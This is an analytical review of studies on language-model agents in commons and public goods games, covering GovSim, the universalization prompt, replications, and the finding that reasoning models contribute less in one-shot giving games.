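In most conversations, the agents settled on a limit at or below the sustainability threshold. An agent that had caught more than the others usually avoided the subject instead of arguing for a larger share. The agents almost never punished each other openly, whereas the people in Ostrom's experiments readily shamed anyone who broke an agreement.

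These observations make it plausible that the chat worked by producing an explicit limit. An experimenter could test this by letting agents announce a number but not discuss it.

### Four tests of separate skills

To find out why some models did better than others, the researchers gave each model four kinds of problem outside the game. They generated 150 of each kind from a template with different numbers, and compared each model's accuracy with its average survival time. The examples in the table use a lake with 60 tonnes of fish. R², which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in survival time that a straight-line fit to the test scores accounts for.

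| Test | Example | Correct answer | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | If each fisherman catches 8 tonnes, how many will there be next month? | 40 | 0.69 |
| Choice of catch | How many tonnes would you catch this month, from 0 to 60? | 6 or fewer | 0.92 |
| Limit, equal catches assumed | If all catch the same amount, what is the most each can take so that at least 60 tonnes remain after doubling? | 6 | 0.76 |
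| Limit, no assumption given | What is the most each can take so that at least 60 tonnes remain after doubling? | 6 | 0.82 |

All four relationships are strong and statistically significant, with p-values below 0.001. Choosing a sustainable catch was by far the hardest test for the better models. Even the best model did so only about 30% of the time, averaged over the three stories. Piatti and colleagues take this low rate as further evidence that the successful groups relied on conversation.

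The choice-of-catch test has the highest R², at 0.92, but it is almost the same task as the game. It repeats GovSim's harvest question with the same rules and current stock. For the seven models whose runs always collapsed in the first month, one answer to this question from each agent determined the outcome of every run. The high R² is mainly evidence that models behave in the game as they do when asked the same question outside it, and little evidence of what causes that behavior.

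The last test may measure a model's readiness to assume equality more than its ability to predict others. Piatti and colleagues interpret it as a measure of whether a model can form beliefs about other agents, and they stress its link with survival in their introduction. But the problem is the previous one with a sentence removed, and it gives no information about the other fishers. A model scores by assuming that everyone will take an equal share. If it expected its neighbours to be greedy and answered that its own limit depended on them, it would be marked wrong.

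### Specific skills or general capability

The regressions cover only about 15 models, and 11 of the 16 model versions in the appendix lasted less than two months on average. A line fitted to these data mostly reflects the difference between five large models and the rest. Any test on which those five excel would fit well, even if it had nothing to do with fishing.

Language models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models on 12 tests, in which the average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.73. The common factor behind the scores correlated at about 0.6 with model size. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores on ten benchmarks across 156 models.

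*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that one capability score predicts most results well, but describes a second pattern in which some models, especially Claude models, are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. A specific skill could therefore matter in GovSim. Showing this would require models of similar general capability that differ in the skill, or an experiment that changes the skill while keeping the model the same.

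The individual scores are more informative than the regression lines. Very few models that couldn't calculate the limit when told to assume equal catches lasted long. Among models that got fewer than half of those problems right in a given story, only Qwen-110B averaged more than two months in that story, lasting 3.2 months in the pasture. Knowing how to find the limit, or something closely tied to it, looks close to necessary for lasting long.

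Solving limit problems correctly did not ensure that a model could sustain the river. Claude-3 Opus answered every limit problem about the river correctly when told to assume equal catches, and 99% without that assumption, but all five of its river runs collapsed in the first month. GPT-4o scored 76% with the assumption and 73% without it, and its runs lasted an average of 9.2 months.

Poor forecasting could explain the Opus result, since that model predicted the river's next state correctly only 11% of the time. It is a less convincing explanation for Llama-3-70B in the pasture, which forecast the grass correctly in 76% of problems and found the limit in 97% when told to assume equal catches. But when asked how many flocks it would bring, it never chose a sustainable number in 150 attempts, and in the game it stripped the pasture in the first month of every run.

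The study showed that most language models of the time ruined a shared resource almost immediately, even though some could calculate how to preserve it. Its broader claim, that failure "stems from" an inability to analyse long-term effects, is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is mainly correlational. Llama-3-70B might have failed to use the calculation in its decision, predicted that the others would overgraze anyway, or simply pursued its own income. The universalization prompt gives some support to the first explanation, because it stated the relevant limit and lengthened survival by an average of four months across the models tested.

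## Repeating GovSim: smaller models and the "what if everybody did that?" prompt

Piatti and colleagues compared the same models with and without the universalization prompt, a single sentence added to each agent's memory. Because only the prompt changes, this tests the role of calculation more directly than a correlation across models can. They intended the sentence to encourage moral reasoning, but it also included the sustainable catch. Three later studies tested the prompt on other models, and one concluded that most of the benefit came from that number.

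### The moral test and the sentence

People universalize when they judge an action by asking "What if everybody does that?" Piatti and colleagues trace the idea to Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). They also draw on *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), in which Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and others showed that the question shapes people's moral judgements in social dilemmas. Kleiman-Weiner later worked on GovSim.

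The question is most useful when a single act does little harm. A greedy fisher can tell herself that she did no great damage because the lake survives her catch, even though it would not survive five such catches.

A fisher who universalizes works out what would happen if all five fishers took the catch she intends to take, so she doesn't need to forecast what the others will do. She multiplies her catch by five, subtracts the result from the stock and doubles what remains. If the stock is 100 tonnes, a catch of 20 tonnes each leaves an empty lake, 12 leaves 80 tonnes for next month, and 10 leaves 100. By trying a few numbers, she can find the sustainable share without a formula. Piatti and colleagues hoped universalizing would have a similar effect on a naive model that reasons "I should take as many fish as I can".

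However, the sentence they added states the limit instead of asking "what if everybody did that?" It says, in part, that "if everyone takes more than f(t), the shared resources will decrease next month". The harness replaces f(t) with a number, evidently ten for a full lake, which the agent reads while deciding how much to harvest. The agent no longer has to test its own plan, because the prompt supplies the result of the calculation. In GovSim's separate arithmetic tests, the weaker models usually failed to work out this same limit.

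*Theory of Scene* left the hint out of its own GovSim runs because it "would hand the agent, from outside, the reasoning" that a coordination method is supposed to produce. The paper describes the hint as telling an agent what would happen if every agent took as much as that agent is about to take. But the sentence GovSim printed gives the same limit whatever the agent intends. A hint that depended on the agent's plan, as the paper describes, would be closer to Kant's test.

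The sentence may also help agents coordinate. All five read the same number before their first harvest, when they have not yet spoken to each other. Even agents that did not understand the lake would make matching choices if they all tended to pick the number they had read.

With the sentence, groups survived four months longer on average. Each agent's total catch rose by 29 units and efficiency by 24 percentage points, and all three differences had p-values below 0.001. The gains in catch and efficiency are the same result in different units, since 29 is 24% of the 120 units available to each agent. The averages leave out Claude-3 Opus, which was too expensive to run again, and two combinations of model and story that had already lasted the full year without the sentence.

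### Twelve models on the lake

For *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the lake experiment at the University of Amsterdam, using about 70 hours of computing time. They ran eight of the original models and four others three times each with the ordinary prompt, and they report running each three more times with the universalization sentence.

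| Model | Months survived, ordinary prompt | Months survived, sentence added | Catch per agent, sentence added (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 120 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 116 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 120 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 | 89 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 | 74 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 | 61 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 51 |
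| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 | 26 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 20 |

With the ordinary prompt, each model from the original study succeeded or failed at sustaining the lake as it had before. Nine of the 12 models failed. When the "what if everybody did that?" sentence was added, four of those nine sustained the lake for the whole year in every run. These four had never succeeded without the sentence, so the change is too large to be due to luck, even with so few runs.

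GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap version of GPT-4o, changed the most. Without the sentence, the agents took 20 tonnes each and emptied the lake in a month. With it, the group caught all 600 tonnes without any agent exceeding its share, so every agent must have taken exactly ten tonnes every month.

GPT-4o's survival time could not improve, but its result is just as informative. Its agents had been overcautious, catching 71 tonnes each over the year, and adding the sentence raised that by 63%, to 116 tonnes. If the sentence had worked mainly as an appeal to restraint, cautious agents should have caught the same amount or less. The increase is what one would expect if the agents had learned from the sentence how much they could catch without depleting the lake.

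The two Llama-2 models emptied the lake in the first month even with the limit in their prompt. The smaller model exceeded the limit in 80% of its catches and the larger in 70%. They may have misunderstood the limit or ignored it, and the scores don't show which.

Some of the paper's other figures need care. For five models that lasted exactly one month with the ordinary prompt, it lists average catches of 26 to 33 tonnes per agent, although five agents cannot average more than 20 tonnes each from a lake holding 100. In the text, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gains about half a year and the 7-billion version gains nothing, while the tables show the reverse. The tables are more plausible, but the Qwen results are the weakest in the set. Curvo and colleagues state that they used five runs for their new experiments, but they report survival rates of 0.3, which fits one success in three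 runs and is impossible with five.

### Smaller models with reasoning training

Piatti and colleagues concluded that only the largest and most powerful models could sustain a resource. GPT-4o-mini weakens that claim only slightly, because it needed to be given the number. Reasoning models are better counterexamples.

Van Erven and colleagues tested three models with reasoning-oriented training: Phi-4, a fairly small model from Microsoft; DeepSeek-R1, a very large one from the Chinese company DeepSeek; and a distilled version of R1, a smaller model trained on R1's written answers. Such models did better in GovSim than general-purpose models of similar size, but cost more to run. Piatti and colleagues estimated that one simulated year takes about 124,000 tokens (word fragments) of output even with ordinary models, and a long chain of thought before each answer adds to that.

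*Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) focused on small open models, including Phi-4 and several distilled versions of R1. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), reached a sustainable equilibrium. Llama-3-70B, five times its size, depleted the fish stock within two months in Curvo's runs with the ordinary prompt. Silverio and colleagues conclude that better model design and instruction tuning have narrowed the gap between small and large models.

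A long chain of thought could plausibly help in the same way as the universalization sentence. GovSim's harvest question always includes an instruction to think step by step, but a model that habitually tries out numbers and checks them is more likely to find the limit before its first catch. If so, reasoning training lets a small model work out the number that GPT-4o-mini had to read in its prompt.

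But comparisons between models can't establish this, because the reasoning models were also newer than most of the models in the original study and learned from different text. That text may have included the GovSim paper itself, which became public in 2024 and includes the ten-tonne limit. Reasoning training also isn't necessary for a near-maximum catch. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters, caught 119 of a possible 120 tonnes per agent with the ordinary prompt.

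### Numbers and ethical appeals

To separate the effect of the moral idea from that of the number, Silverio and colleagues extended GovSim to a broader set of social reasoning prompts, some with explicit numerical guidance and some with only an abstract ethical principle. They confirmed that GovSim's universalization prompt improves results. But prompts with numbers consistently did better than abstract ones, and the researchers attribute the improvement primarily to the numerical instructions.

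GPT-4o-mini's failure with the ordinary prompt suggests why an ethical appeal might achieve so little. Its five agents took 20 tonnes each, which destroyed the fishery but earned a perfect equality score. They were already dividing the fish equally, so a reminder to be fair would have given them nothing to correct. They lacked the information that the group could safely take only half the fish.

The same difficulty affects the veil of ignorance, which van Erven and colleagues also tried as a prompt. The philosopher John Rawls proposed it as a way to choose fair rules. People should imagine that they don't know which position in society they will hold, so they can't favour their own. This gives them a strong reason to reject a rule that allows one fisher 30 tonnes and the others five. It helps less on GovSim's lake, where all five positions are already identical. A rule of 20 tonnes for everyone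 passes the test as long as nobody works out what happens the next month.

Universalization is better suited to the lake because it directs attention to the total catch. The principle can work without a supplied number, as it did for the Kant-Q agents, but they learned the consequences through long training. A language model that reads "consider what would happen if everyone did the same" has to work out the consequences when it chooses its catch, and if it doesn't multiply that catch by the number of agents, the principle has no effect on how much it takes.

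Van Erven and colleagues varied how abstract their universalization prompts were. Older models benefited significantly from an explicit limit, while newer ones handled an implied limit better. This pattern fits the calculation account, since a model that can work out the limit has less need to be told it. The newer models date from around the start of 2025, and some later models still have trouble. The Qwen3.5 agents in *Theory of Scene* sustained the lake for less than half the year on average, though they were not given the hint and could not talk to each other, and either might have helped.

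GPT-4o-mini's perfect year could have come from understanding the limit or from merely repeating the number in the prompt. The Llama-3 results are evidence against simple copying. Agents running Llama-3-8B never exceeded the limit, but they averaged only 5.5 tonnes a month from a lake that was always full. They evidently treated ten tonnes as a ceiling to stay well below, and didn't work out that a full lake gains nothing from the fish they left.

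A prompt that gave a false limit, such as 15 tonnes per agent, would be a sharper test. If all five agents took that much, 25 tonnes would remain and grow to 50, half the original stock. An agent that checked the limit against the growth rule would reject it, while one that trusted the prompt would deplete the lake.

### Japanese instructions and a house full of trash

If a model's choices depend only on calculation, they should stay the same whenever the mathematics does. Curvo and colleagues tested this by translating the fishing scenario into Japanese and then by replacing the fish with trash.

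They chose Japanese because the culture emphasizes group harmony, which they thought might make agents instructed in Japanese more cooperative. They machine-translated the prompts with DeepL, and a Japanese speaker reviewed part of the translation. DeepSeek-V3 again kept the lake for the whole year, and GPT-4o-mini again lost it in the first month. The paper gives GPT-4o's survival time as 11 months in one place and 12 in another. Twelve is more likely, because the paper also reports no over-use for this model, and a full lake cannot shrink unless somebody takes more than an equal share.

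Curvo and colleagues concluded that the language made no significant difference. That holds for survival, but the catches changed. DeepSeek-V3's agents caught 119 tonnes each in English and 86 in Japanese, while GPT-4o's went from 71 to 87. GPT-4o-mini's agents had all taken 20 tonnes in English, but in Japanese they divided the fish very unevenly, with an equality score of 0.54. The paper gives no measure of variation for the Japanese runs, so some of this may be noise. But DeepSeek-V3's English catch was within a tonne of the maximum and barely varied between runs, so a loss of 33 tonnes per agent is hard to dismiss. In Japanese, the model could apparently still keep the fishery from collapsing but was less able, or less inclined, to find the best catch.

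Results changed much more in the trash version. Five housemates share a house where trash builds up, and each decides how much to take out, which requires time and effort. If the trash reaches 100 units, the house becomes unlivable. Curvo and colleagues designed the game to have the same mathematical structure as the lake game. Of the 11 models they tried in both, only three kept fish in the lake in every run with the ordinary prompt, but eight, including GPT-4o-mini, kept the house livable in every run. Llama-2-7B, which had emptied the lake in a month even when it was given the limit, kept the house livable for 11 months on average.

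Curvo and colleagues relate the difference to loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. A simpler explanation is that a large number has opposite effects in the two stories. An agent that answers "20" because 100 divided by five is 20 helps to empty the lake, but in the house the same crude rule makes it do more than its share of the cleaning and so appear public-spirited. Qwen2.5-0.5B showed the reverse pattern, which also fits this explanation. Most of its agents' catches on the lake were within the limit, but it lost the house immediately.

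In the house, agents also discussed taking turns, which they never did on the lake, perhaps because the models' training data included a great deal about how people share household chores. In one published exchange, five DeepSeek-V3 agents had agreed to remove at least 15 units each but removed 7, 11, 10, 14 and 8. They all knew the target, so better arithmetic would not have prevented the shortfall. They then lowered the minimum to 12 and asked one volunteer a month to remove five more. The same model had fished steadily on the lake, but in the house its agents repeatedly cut back their effort and then had to make up for it.

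### How much calculation explains

For several models, the missing limit was a cause of the collapse on the lake. When Curvo and colleagues changed one sentence and kept the model, rules and conversation the same, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Llama-3 models went from failing almost immediately to lasting a full year. Silverio's comparison makes it likely that the number in that sentence caused the improvement, although the number was not enough for the Llama-2 models.

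In the original study, Llama-3-70B could usually calculate the pasture's limit but never kept to it when choosing how many flocks to bring. When the prompt stated the limit, the same model sustained the lake's fish stock for a year. The comparison is loose because the scenarios differ, but it suggests that the model didn't calculate the limit before choosing, even though it could. Reasoning training may help partly by making models more likely to calculate the limit first.

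These results are much weaker evidence about whether agents are willing to cooperate. When the fish in a lake replenish, an agent that knows the sustainable limit often has a selfish reason to respect it. In a one-shot public goods game, an agent has no such reason to give, and some reasoning models contribute less than ordinary ones when giving loses them money.

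## A public goods game in which reasoning models contribute less

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested language models in a game where every contribution costs the giver money. Three of the researchers had also worked on GovSim. OpenAI's reasoning models contributed less than ordinary models, and most agents running o1-mini gave little or nothing. The experiments ran from January to March 2025 on models that are now out of date, but researchers still disagree about what the result means.

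### Two groups, one with sanctions

Seven agents running the same model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first joins one of two groups, only one of which allows sanctions. It then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its group's fund. The harness multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members.

The agents cannot send messages. Each sees its own last five rounds and what the other agents did and earned, but the harness renumbers the others every round. An agent therefore cannot build a reputation or take revenge on a particular player.

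Members of the sanctioning group see one another's contributions and can then spend up to 20 more tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment takes three away. Agents keep whatever they don't spend. The example records in the prompts show that agents in the other group also keep a second 20 tokens.

If agent *i* pays in *c*ᵢ and its group has *n* members, its payoff for the round is

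Agent *i*'s payoff is 20 − *c*ᵢ + (1.6/*n*) × (sum of the group's contributions) + 20 − (tokens *i* spends on sanctions) + (reward tokens *i* receives) − 3 × (punishment tokens *i* receives), where *c*ᵢ is *i*'s contribution and *n* is the group size.

When all seven agents share a group, a token in the fund returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that gave it. If everyone gives 20 tokens, the fund grows from 140 to 224 and pays each agent 32. Each agent then ends the round with 52 if it leaves its second 20 tokens unspent, compared with 40 if nobody gives anything. A single free rider among six full contributors ends with 67.4, and the contributors end with 47.4 each.

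Punishment can reverse this incentive. A member that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains about 15.4. If each of the other six members spends one token on punishing it, the free rider loses 18. But each of the six keeps more tokens by leaving the punishment to the others, so enforcing cooperation is also a social dilemma.

The return on a contributed token also depends on how many agents join the group. It is 0.8 tokens in a group of two, and under the printed formula an agent alone in its group gets back 1.6 tokens for each one it contributes.

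### What the groups contributed

The rules come from a 2006 experiment in which Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach found that people increasingly moved to the sanctioning group, even when they had first preferred the group without sanctions. In the table, free-riding means giving five tokens or fewer.

| Players | Mean contribution, of 20 | Payoff per round | Chose the sanctioning group | Free-riding |
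|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2006 experiment | 18.3 | not given | 93% (final rounds) | near 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 37.0 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 43% | 7% |
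| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 43.5 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 28% | 69% |

Every ordinary model contributed more on average than every reasoning model. Llama-3.3-70B contributed about as much as people did. To enforce cooperation, people punished 1.66 times for every reward, while all the models rewarded more than they punished.

GPT-4o earned the most, even though it gave five tokens fewer per round than Llama-3.3-70B. The payoff formula explains why. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, so it costs the group nothing. A punishment costs the group four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. The average payoff is therefore

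40 + 0.6 × (mean contribution) − 4 × (punishment tokens per agent).

Without any punishment, GPT-4o's contributions would have earned it 48.2 tokens a round, almost exactly what it got. Llama-3.3-70B's would have earned it 51.2, which is 4.4 more than it got. That difference corresponds to about one punishment token per agent per round.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four patterns of behaviour over time:

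- The four ordinary models were "increasingly cooperative": they built up high contributions and kept them there.
- o1-mini was "increasingly defecting". Its agents left the sanctioning group, and their contributions fell towards zero.
- o3-mini at low and medium effort showed "no change", giving around ten tokens regardless of results.
- o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort were "unstable", swinging between giving and withholding.

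The label "unstable" deserves caution because the researchers could afford only one run each of o1-preview, which cost $55 a run, and o3-mini at high effort. The curves for the other models average five runs, which would smooth out similar swings.

Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini also played variations of the game, with one run per variation. Llama-3.3-70B stayed generous throughout. When the prompt described the game as a community project, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46%. When the multiplier rose from 1.6 to 2.5, which reduces how much a player loses by contributing, o1-mini's mean contribution fell from 5.4 tokens to 1.4. A single run can't establish either change, but neither suggests that o1-mini has a fixed level of generosity.

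### The reasons agents gave

The prompts asked agents to justify every decision, and GPT-4o sorted the justifications into 15 types, of which one decision could have several. When choosing a contribution, agents in the increasingly cooperative groups appealed to cooperation 91.5% of the time, compared with 28.1% for o1-mini. o1-mini argued from free-riding in 28.3% of cases and from the game's equilibrium in 35.9%. In the cooperative groups those figures were 0.1% and 3.6%. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In a single round of this game without sanctions, that means nobody gives.)

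The cooperative agents also cited their own payoff, in 84.5% of cases. One Llama-3.3-70B agent explained a contribution of 20 tokens as a way to maximize "the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". Counting only the fund, this is wrong, since an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets back 4.6 from them. It may still have been right in that group. The published ratio of punishments to rewards implies that Llama's agents spent most of their sanctioning tokens on rewards, and if the rewards went mainly to large contributors, contributing could have increased the agent's payoff.

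An o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", which was true for that round.

These justifications are weak evidence of what caused the models' choices. The researchers grouped the models by behavior before comparing their stated reasons, so some match between the two was almost guaranteed. A model can also write a justification that had no influence on its choice. The reply format put the reasoning before the number, so even ordinary models wrote a short argument before contributing. The study therefore compares brief deliberation with long deliberation and has no condition without deliberation.

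### More effort, higher contributions and lower payoffs

The ordinary and reasoning models differ in size, training data and developer. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of OpenAI's other training choices. The study comes closest to a controlled test with o3-mini, which users can set to low, medium or high reasoning effort.

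As reasoning effort increased, o3-mini's mean contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. Payoffs nevertheless fell from 43.7 to 41.5 and then 37.0.

Punishment can account for the fall in payoffs. Without it, agents would have earned 45.6, 46.6 and 47.5 tokens at low, medium and high effort, given what they contributed. Their actual payoffs were 1.9, 5.2 and 10.6 tokens lower, which corresponds to about 0.5, 1.3 and 2.6 punishment tokens per agent per round. (The paper's cumulative payoff for medium effort implies a somewhat smaller shortfall of 3.7 tokens.) Between low and high effort, the extra contributions added about two tokens per agent, while the extra punishment removed almost nine.

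The punishment may also have done little to raise contributions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had language-model agents play a four-player public goods game with costly sanctions and found no gain in cooperation at any model size tested. The agents often punished the most conspicuous contributor, sometimes in the first round, before any agent could have had a grievance.

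The mean for high effort is also misleading. About 66% of contributions were 15 tokens or more and 30% were five or fewer, so contributions of 12 or 13 were unusual. With only one run, the trend across the three settings is suggestive at best, but contributions did not consistently fall as reasoning increased, even within this study.

### Switching reasoning on in the same model

Li and Shirado (2025) ran more direct tests in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. The title comes from a 2012 study by Rand, Greene and Nowak, in which people who decided quickly gave more than people who took their time. Later studies of people have had mixed results.

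The public goods game has four players with 100 points each. Each player either contributes all 100 or keeps them. The game doubles the contributions and splits them equally among the four players, so each contributed point returns half a point to its giver. The players choose once, but the prompt describes future interaction as "uncertain".

The first experiment used only GPT-4o, which contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado made it write out a chain of reasoning first, its contribution rate dropped sharply at five or six steps and was 33% at 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut the rate by 57.7%.

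The model was the same throughout, so differences between models cannot explain the drop. But the extra steps may have given the model a new goal as well as a calculation to do. In one five-step example, GPT-4o ended by considering uncertainty and maximizing self-interest, although the game's instructions never told it to pursue its own interest.

Li and Shirado then compared five pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models. In the public goods game, GPT-4o cooperated 96% of the time and o1 20%. The rate fell from 100% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2% for its "Thinking" counterpart, and from 23% for DeepSeek-V3 to zero for DeepSeek-R1. The models in each pair were trained separately, so these comparisons have the same weakness as the one between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini.

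The other two pairs are more informative because each compares one model with its thinking mode off and on. Turning on thinking cut contributions by Alibaba's Qwen3-30B from 64 in 100 trials to none. It also cut the model's cooperation from 100 to none in a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed much less, falling from 99 to 93 in the public goods game and from 100 to 96 in the prisoner's dilemma.

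Comparing separately trained models can give a misleading picture of what reasoning does. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) provides an example from outside cooperation games, using a conversational quality called warm restraint. Comparisons between separately trained models suggested that reasoning did serious harm, but when thinking was switched on and off within 11 models, none did significantly worse with thinking on and three improved.

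Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 agents play together in groups of four for ten rounds. Groups with more o1 agents cooperated less. In groups with two of each, 57.5% of first choices were cooperative, and the rate later settled below 50%. The GPT-4o agents gave less as they met free riders, while the o1 agents gave slightly more than they had at first. The o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, at least in the early rounds, but all-o1 groups did worst.

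The paper reports total earnings of 3,932 points for groups of four GPT-4o agents and 740 for groups of four o1 agents, a more than fivefold difference. However, a group that never contributes keeps 4,000 points over ten rounds, and each contribution adds a net 100 points to the group's total, so these figures seem to be gains above 4,000. If so, the groups ended with about 7,900 and 4,700 points, and the GPT-4o groups earned roughly two-thirds more.

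### Later evidence on the same question

The two 2025 papers quickly became standard references. *CoopEval* (2026), for example, cites both as evidence that training models to reason makes them less cooperative. Other work from 2026 suggests that the relationship between reasoning and cooperation is more complicated.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company developed a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, generation or reasoning capability did. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative from one generation to the next, while cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

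In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replied directly to the claim that reasoning makes agents selfish. In their donation game, a donor can give up an amount *c* so that another agent gains a larger amount *b*. No pair meets twice, so the recipient cannot return the favour. But if the recipient can tell everyone how the donor behaved, later donors can refuse to help an agent with a bad reputation. Self-interested agents can then sustain cooperation if the game has no known end and they value a payoff in the next round at least *c*/*b* times as much as the same payoff now.

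Without gossip, all four models that Zhu and colleagues classed as reasoning models refused to donate, while two of the four chat models sometimes donated. With gossip and no fixed end, DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode donated every time and o4-mini donated 98% of the time. When the game had a known last round, reasoning models mostly refused even with gossip. The researchers conclude that reasoning models respond more closely to incentives and are not inherently less cooperative.

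The classification of reasoning models is loose because it includes Kimi-K2-Instruct, which answers without a long chain of thought. DeepSeek-V3.1 allows a cleaner comparison because the same model can run with thinking on or off. The table lists it with the other models that researchers tested both ways.

| Model | Game | Cooperation, thinking off | Cooperation, thinking on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
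| Qwen3-30B | Public goods, one choice | 64% | 0% | Li and Shirado |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Public goods, one choice | 99% | 93% | Li and Shirado |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ten cooperation games, pooled | 28.5% | 26.5% | Affonso |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ten cooperation games, pooled | 39–40% | 39–40% | Affonso |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Donation, no gossip | 0% | 0% | Zhu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Donation, gossip and no known end | 94% | 100% | Zhu and colleagues |

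Only Qwen3-30B shows a collapse. The small differences in Affonso's games may partly reflect the set-up, since the standard models also wrote out visible reasoning before they chose. An average over ten games could also hide opposite changes in different games.

Models can act selfishly even when they answer without reasoning. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) compared direct answers with two forms of reasoning in four models. When answering directly, the larger models avoided the selfish equilibrium, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama defected in almost every round. Chain-of-thought reasoning did not uniformly move the larger models towards the equilibrium.

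The choice of game can matter as much as reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B, the most generous model in the game with sanctions, also contributed nearly every time in a three-player public goods game in *The Memory Curse* (2026). But in Affonso's cooperation games, it cooperated only 14% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22% after its opponent defected. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in at least 96% of Li and Shirado's trials of the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma, but its cooperation rate never exceeded 18.5% in any round of Affonso's games.

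Part of that gap could come from how the options were presented. Li and Shirado always labeled cooperation "Option A", so a model that tends to pick the first option would look cooperative. Affonso randomized both the labels and their order.

### Why reasoning can help on a lake and hurt in a fund

The results so far fit the explanation that reasoning helps an agent calculate which action is best for its own score. That action differs between the two games.

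Better calculation makes agents look more cooperative on the lake and less cooperative in a one-shot public goods game without sanctions, even if their attitude to the others is the same. On the lake, restraint can serve a patient agent's own interest, and an agent that miscalculates typically takes too much. In the public goods game, an agent always earns the most by giving nothing, so one that miscalculates gives too much.

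If this is right, changing the incentives should change what a reasoning model does. Zhu's gossip experiment shows such a change, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds another in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In the standard game, all of its nine models except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then told the models how similar their opponent was to them. An agent facing an exact copy can expect the copy to make the same choice, so cooperating leads to mutual cooperation. Six models moved steadily from full defection at 0% similarity to full cooperation at 100%, and higher reasoning effort brought behaviour closer to the formal theory. The effect was much harder to obtain in a public goods game with more than two players.

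A model can also cooperate less at the end of a single repeated game, when the incentives change. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten, when nobody could retaliate. Borah found a similar switch in a commons game with GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. In round 11, the agent playing the king still justified its restraint by the need to preserve the resource. In round 12, the last, it wrote that it would optimize for the final round and took a larger share.

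Calculation cannot fully explain the lower contributions, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed 93% of the time with thinking on, even though the game's arithmetic is easy. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds. An agent can evidently know the selfish optimum and not choose it, so the effect of reasoning also depends on the agent's goal. Zhu told agents to maximize their own long-term payoff, while Guzman Piedrahita deliberately set no goal in the prompts.

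o1-mini also failed to find a good selfish plan for the whole game. Its agents averaged 39.8 tokens a round, slightly less than the 40 they would have earned by never contributing or punishing, while GPT-4o's agents averaged 48.1. The prompts printed in the paper give the current round but not which round is last, so a far-sighted selfish agent had reason to help build a cooperative group and stay in it. o1-mini's reasoning identified the best move for a single round but missed the larger gain available over all 15 rounds.

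Li and Shirado propose a different explanation. Researchers developed some reasoning techniques for contests such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, and reasoning models may therefore treat every game that way. This should make them cooperate less even when cooperating would leave them better off. DeepSeek-V3.1's perfect record with gossip is evidence against this explanation, but it is not conclusive because it comes from one model in one game.

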